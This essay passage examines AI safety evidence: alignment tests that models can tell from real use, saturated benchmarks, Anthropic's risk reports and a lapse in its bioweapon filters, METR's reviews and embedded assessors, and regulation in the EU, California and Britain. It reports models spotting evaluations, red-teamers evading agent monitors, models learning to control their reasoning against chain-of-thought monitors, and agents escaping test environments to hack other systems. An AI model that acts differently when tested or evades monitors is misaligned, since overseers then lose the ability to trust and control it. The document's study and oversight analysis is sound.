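There is some evidence for the second worry. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looked fake. If two successive models get the same score on the same alignment test, that score could therefore be weaker evidence about the newer one.

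Tests of ability can also stop being informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the best task-based tests of AI research ability had *saturated*, meaning that models did too well for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, and raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It had also changed two of its danger thresholds since its February report, so "below the threshold" doesn't always mean the same thing in both reports.

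The August report also corrected an old mistake. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the number of conversations affected. Anthropic had not noticed the problem when it wrote its February report, and it has since raised its rating for that period. The mistake was in a statement about the safeguards and had nothing to do with the new models. Every later report that copied the statement would have repeated the mistake.

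### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, has a formal rule for reusing an assessment. A developer that signs the code should normally hire independent evaluators for each new frontier model, but it doesn't have to if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, according to a guide to the new laws by METR (2026).

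Appendix 2 of the code sets the conditions, which the developer has to meet separately for each kind of risk. It first needs a *safe reference model*. This is normally a model that has been through the code's full assessment with an acceptable result, and that the developer knows well. Then three things must be true of the new model:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
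- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It has no known differences in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk.

This is a sensible rule for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Comparing every new model with one that has had a full assessment also prevents risk from building up unnoticed. If each model only had to be about as safe as the one before, ten increases of 3% in risk would compound to 34% without anyone reassessing anything.

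The benchmark condition is weakest when tests have saturated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks, although only GPT-6 Astra could take over AISI's well-defended network. On a slightly easier test, both models might have scored 100%, and GPT-6 Astra would have looked no more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol. The third condition should catch this, but only if the developer has noticed the difference between the models.

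The rule also carries over any mistake in the original assessment. Suppose a company had used a 2025 model as its safe reference, wrongly believing that the biological filters covered every conversation. A new model with the same filters and the same gap would have met the condition on safeguards, because the company knew of no difference between the two models.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

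METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, on terms that have varied, as the table shows for 2026. The first two rows come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The October row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the last row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

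| Review | What the reviewers saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Evidence generally clear, but more analysis needed in places |
| May: automated research, February report | Report and non-public materials | The report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| October: misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Published without redactions, though Anthropic could have vetoed it |
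| November: automated research, August report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Catastrophic risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

The judgement in May was about Anthropic's argument for its claim that the risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research was very low. The claim could be true even if the report did not show it, but readers would then have to take Anthropic's word for it.

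The November disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public August report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

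KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic's sentence was defensible if read literally, but no one can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a reader who took it as a clear "no" would have been misled.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and did its own analysis rather than only reviewing a report. The reviewers saw internal surveys, scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential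 RSI in 2027*.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

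The public can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, because readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

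Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, and a stronger reason for secrecy than offshore oil companies usually have. But the redactions still mean no second team can repeat the analysis unless Anthropic gives it access.

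Access probably affects what reviewers conclude. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. The October reviewers had only the report, so they had no such opportunity to change their minds. Comparing the two reviews can't show whether the October team would have been more critical with the November team's access, because the teams reviewed different sections.

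Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. METR's and Anthropic's positions were therefore closer than the August report suggests, although their reasoning differed.

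METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it free access to their models and decide whether to invite it. After its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game them. No other outside organisation has published such a run of reviews, so there is no way to measure whether two competent reviewers would agree.

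### Repeating a test and moving a method

To check the test results in a safety argument, someone has to repeat the tests or try new ones on the same safeguards. A reviewer could find no flaw in the argument even if the results were wrong.

METR's *Updates* describe how a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies had presumably tested these systems themselves, so the results are good evidence that a company's own tests miss vulnerabilities. They don't show which company's monitoring is better, because the testers and the systems were different.

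METR has also checked whether a finding at one company holds at others. Google DeepMind had studied whether a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch the model misbehaving. In August 2025, Cheng and Kwa of METR repeated the study on other companies' models and found that Claude and GPT models, like Google's Gemini, struggled to evade monitors. Safety-case methods mostly lack this kind of independent reproduction, in which different researchers test a claim on different systems.

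A result that transferred across three companies in 2025 may not hold for a newer model from one of them. In April 2026, METR researchers trained four models on a small number of examples in which the model had to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. On tasks unlike those examples, the average share of cases in which the models could control their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but a developer could cause such a change by accident. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor reliably.

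Applying a whole method at another company is harder than repeating one test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR applied one method at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. METR assessed how likely the AI agents each company used internally were to start operating outside that company's control. The pilot shows that four competitors will let one outside assessor ask them the same questions. But METR both designed and applied the method, so the pilot is not evidence that another assessor could use it.

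Comparisons between companies also depend on choices that are easy to miss. Martino Lena gives the example of refusals. If GPT-6 Astra refuses a dangerous task, testers are left unsure whether it could have done the task. OpenAI chose to count refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done what was asked.

Suppose two companies give equally capable models the same 100 dangerous tasks, and each model completes 40, refuses 30 and fails at 30. The first company counts refusals as successes and reports 70%, while the second counts them as failures and reports 40%. If the danger threshold is 50%, only the first company's model would be classed as dangerous. OpenAI uses the first company's method, which is more cautious, and disclosed this. But a regulator who saw only the headline scores would still wrongly conclude that the first model is more dangerous than the second.

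### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Unlike with the October review, Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

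OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Continuous access should help with some of the problems in the risk reports. Someone on site in March can see that a filter is off, rather than depending in August on a report whose writers may not have known. METR also works at both companies, so it could apply one method to both and compare the results, if its agreements allow.

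The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can impose penalties. METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release. The companies also choose which evaluators to let in. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving Britain's AISI access, days before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, which would bring the arrangement closer to bank supervision.

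### Tests that outsiders can replay

Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, wants outsiders to be able to check the evidence without joining the company. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that nobody outside can currently confirm that the model a company tested is the one people are using, or that the published record of the test is complete. A company can also change a model without changing its name. Tang proposes three steps:

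1. The company publishes a *hash* of each version it deploys. This is a short code calculated from the model's files, which changes if anyone alters them. The company also runs the model in a way that always gives the same output for the same input.
2. It runs the safety tests inside a sealed part of a computer that records everything and can prove that nobody has tampered with the record.
3. It deposits an exact copy of the model with a third party, which releases it under conditions fixed in advance, such as when public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and replay the tests.

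Until the release, a company could use *zero-knowledge proofs*, a mathematical technique that could show the model produced a given output without revealing the model.

The proposal deals well with changes like the infusion pump's new processor, because a hash clearly shows when the version is no longer the one that was tested. This check would be harder to get around than a written assurance in a report that nothing important has changed.

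A repeatable test can still be a bad one, like many of the techniques that Graydon and Holloway re-ran. A company could also run a test many times in private and then record the best attempt, unless it had to announce the official run beforehand. A hash of the model covers only the model, so in the case of the contractor conversations it would have stayed the same while the filters were off.

The third step also has a built-in delay. By the time outsiders can replay the tests, the model is obsolete and any harm has probably happened. The prospect of being caught later may still make companies more careful. Tang does not report that any company has tried all three steps together.

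### Safety evidence under three legal systems

A company that operates in Europe, California and Britain would like to prepare its safety evidence once. The table compares what each place asks for. Its source for Europe and California is METR's guide, and its source for Britain is *Guardrails for growth*, a report that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee is a group of MPs, so its report has no legal force.

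| | European code | California's SB 53 | British committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026; voluntary to sign, but other developers must show they comply with the AI Act in another way | In force since January 2026 | Recommendations to the government |
| Evidence before release | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office, justifying why the risks are acceptable | Published summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Wants developers to supply safety evidence |
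| Outside checks | Independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless "similarly safe or safer" | Developer must say how far third parties were involved | Wants independent verification of safety claims and a legal right of access to models |
| Enforcement | Regulator can demand documents, test models and request corrections | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Wants a power to restrict or halt deployment |

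The European report is the closest to a safety case, because the developer has to argue that the remaining risks are acceptable. But the developer still sets the criteria, and Martino Lena objects that the code gives developers considerable discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements, so that it can compare their choices.

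The AI Office has barely begun to use its powers. In early December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations could show how the Commission judges a developer's evidence after an incident.

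SB 53 depends more on publicity. A developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined for not following it. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, normally every three months. But the law doesn't require an independent check of the claims. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

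In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to the law. They see it as a first step that produces evidence for later policies, and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models. One author has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the Californian agency that receives the reports.

Illinois has formally gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to METR, the auditor will check whether the developer followed its framework and published the required reports, but not whether its models are safe. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in military audits.

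One document could probably serve as the core for all three systems. A full European model report would contain most of what California wants in its published summary, and a British regulator would want to see much of the same evidence. The developer would still have to fill some gaps:

- For California, it would have to publish the required parts, add an account of how it followed its framework, and report separately on internal use. The European report goes to the AI Office, and the developer has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.
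- For Europe, a Californian report would need a justification of the remaining risks and, usually, an independent evaluation. It would also have to cover harmful manipulation, which is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks.
- For Britain, nobody can yet say what the document would need, because the committee's first complaint is that the government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable.

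The legal systems also cover different models. The European rules generally start at 10^25 computing operations in training and the Californian rules at 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could require a report under the European rules but not the Californian ones.

A shared document would save developers effort, but its acceptance in one place would be weak evidence that it would be accepted elsewhere. As with reactor designs, regulators can share a measurement more easily than a judgement. With AI models, regulators also have no foreign approval to recognise, since neither the European code nor SB 53 requires a developer to wait for a regulator to approve its evidence before releasing a model.

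The British committee's proposals come closest to changing that, because they combine evidence before release with a power to block the release. AISI already has the technical skill to examine the evidence, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so a new British law could keep a model off the British market more easily than it could change how the developer builds it.
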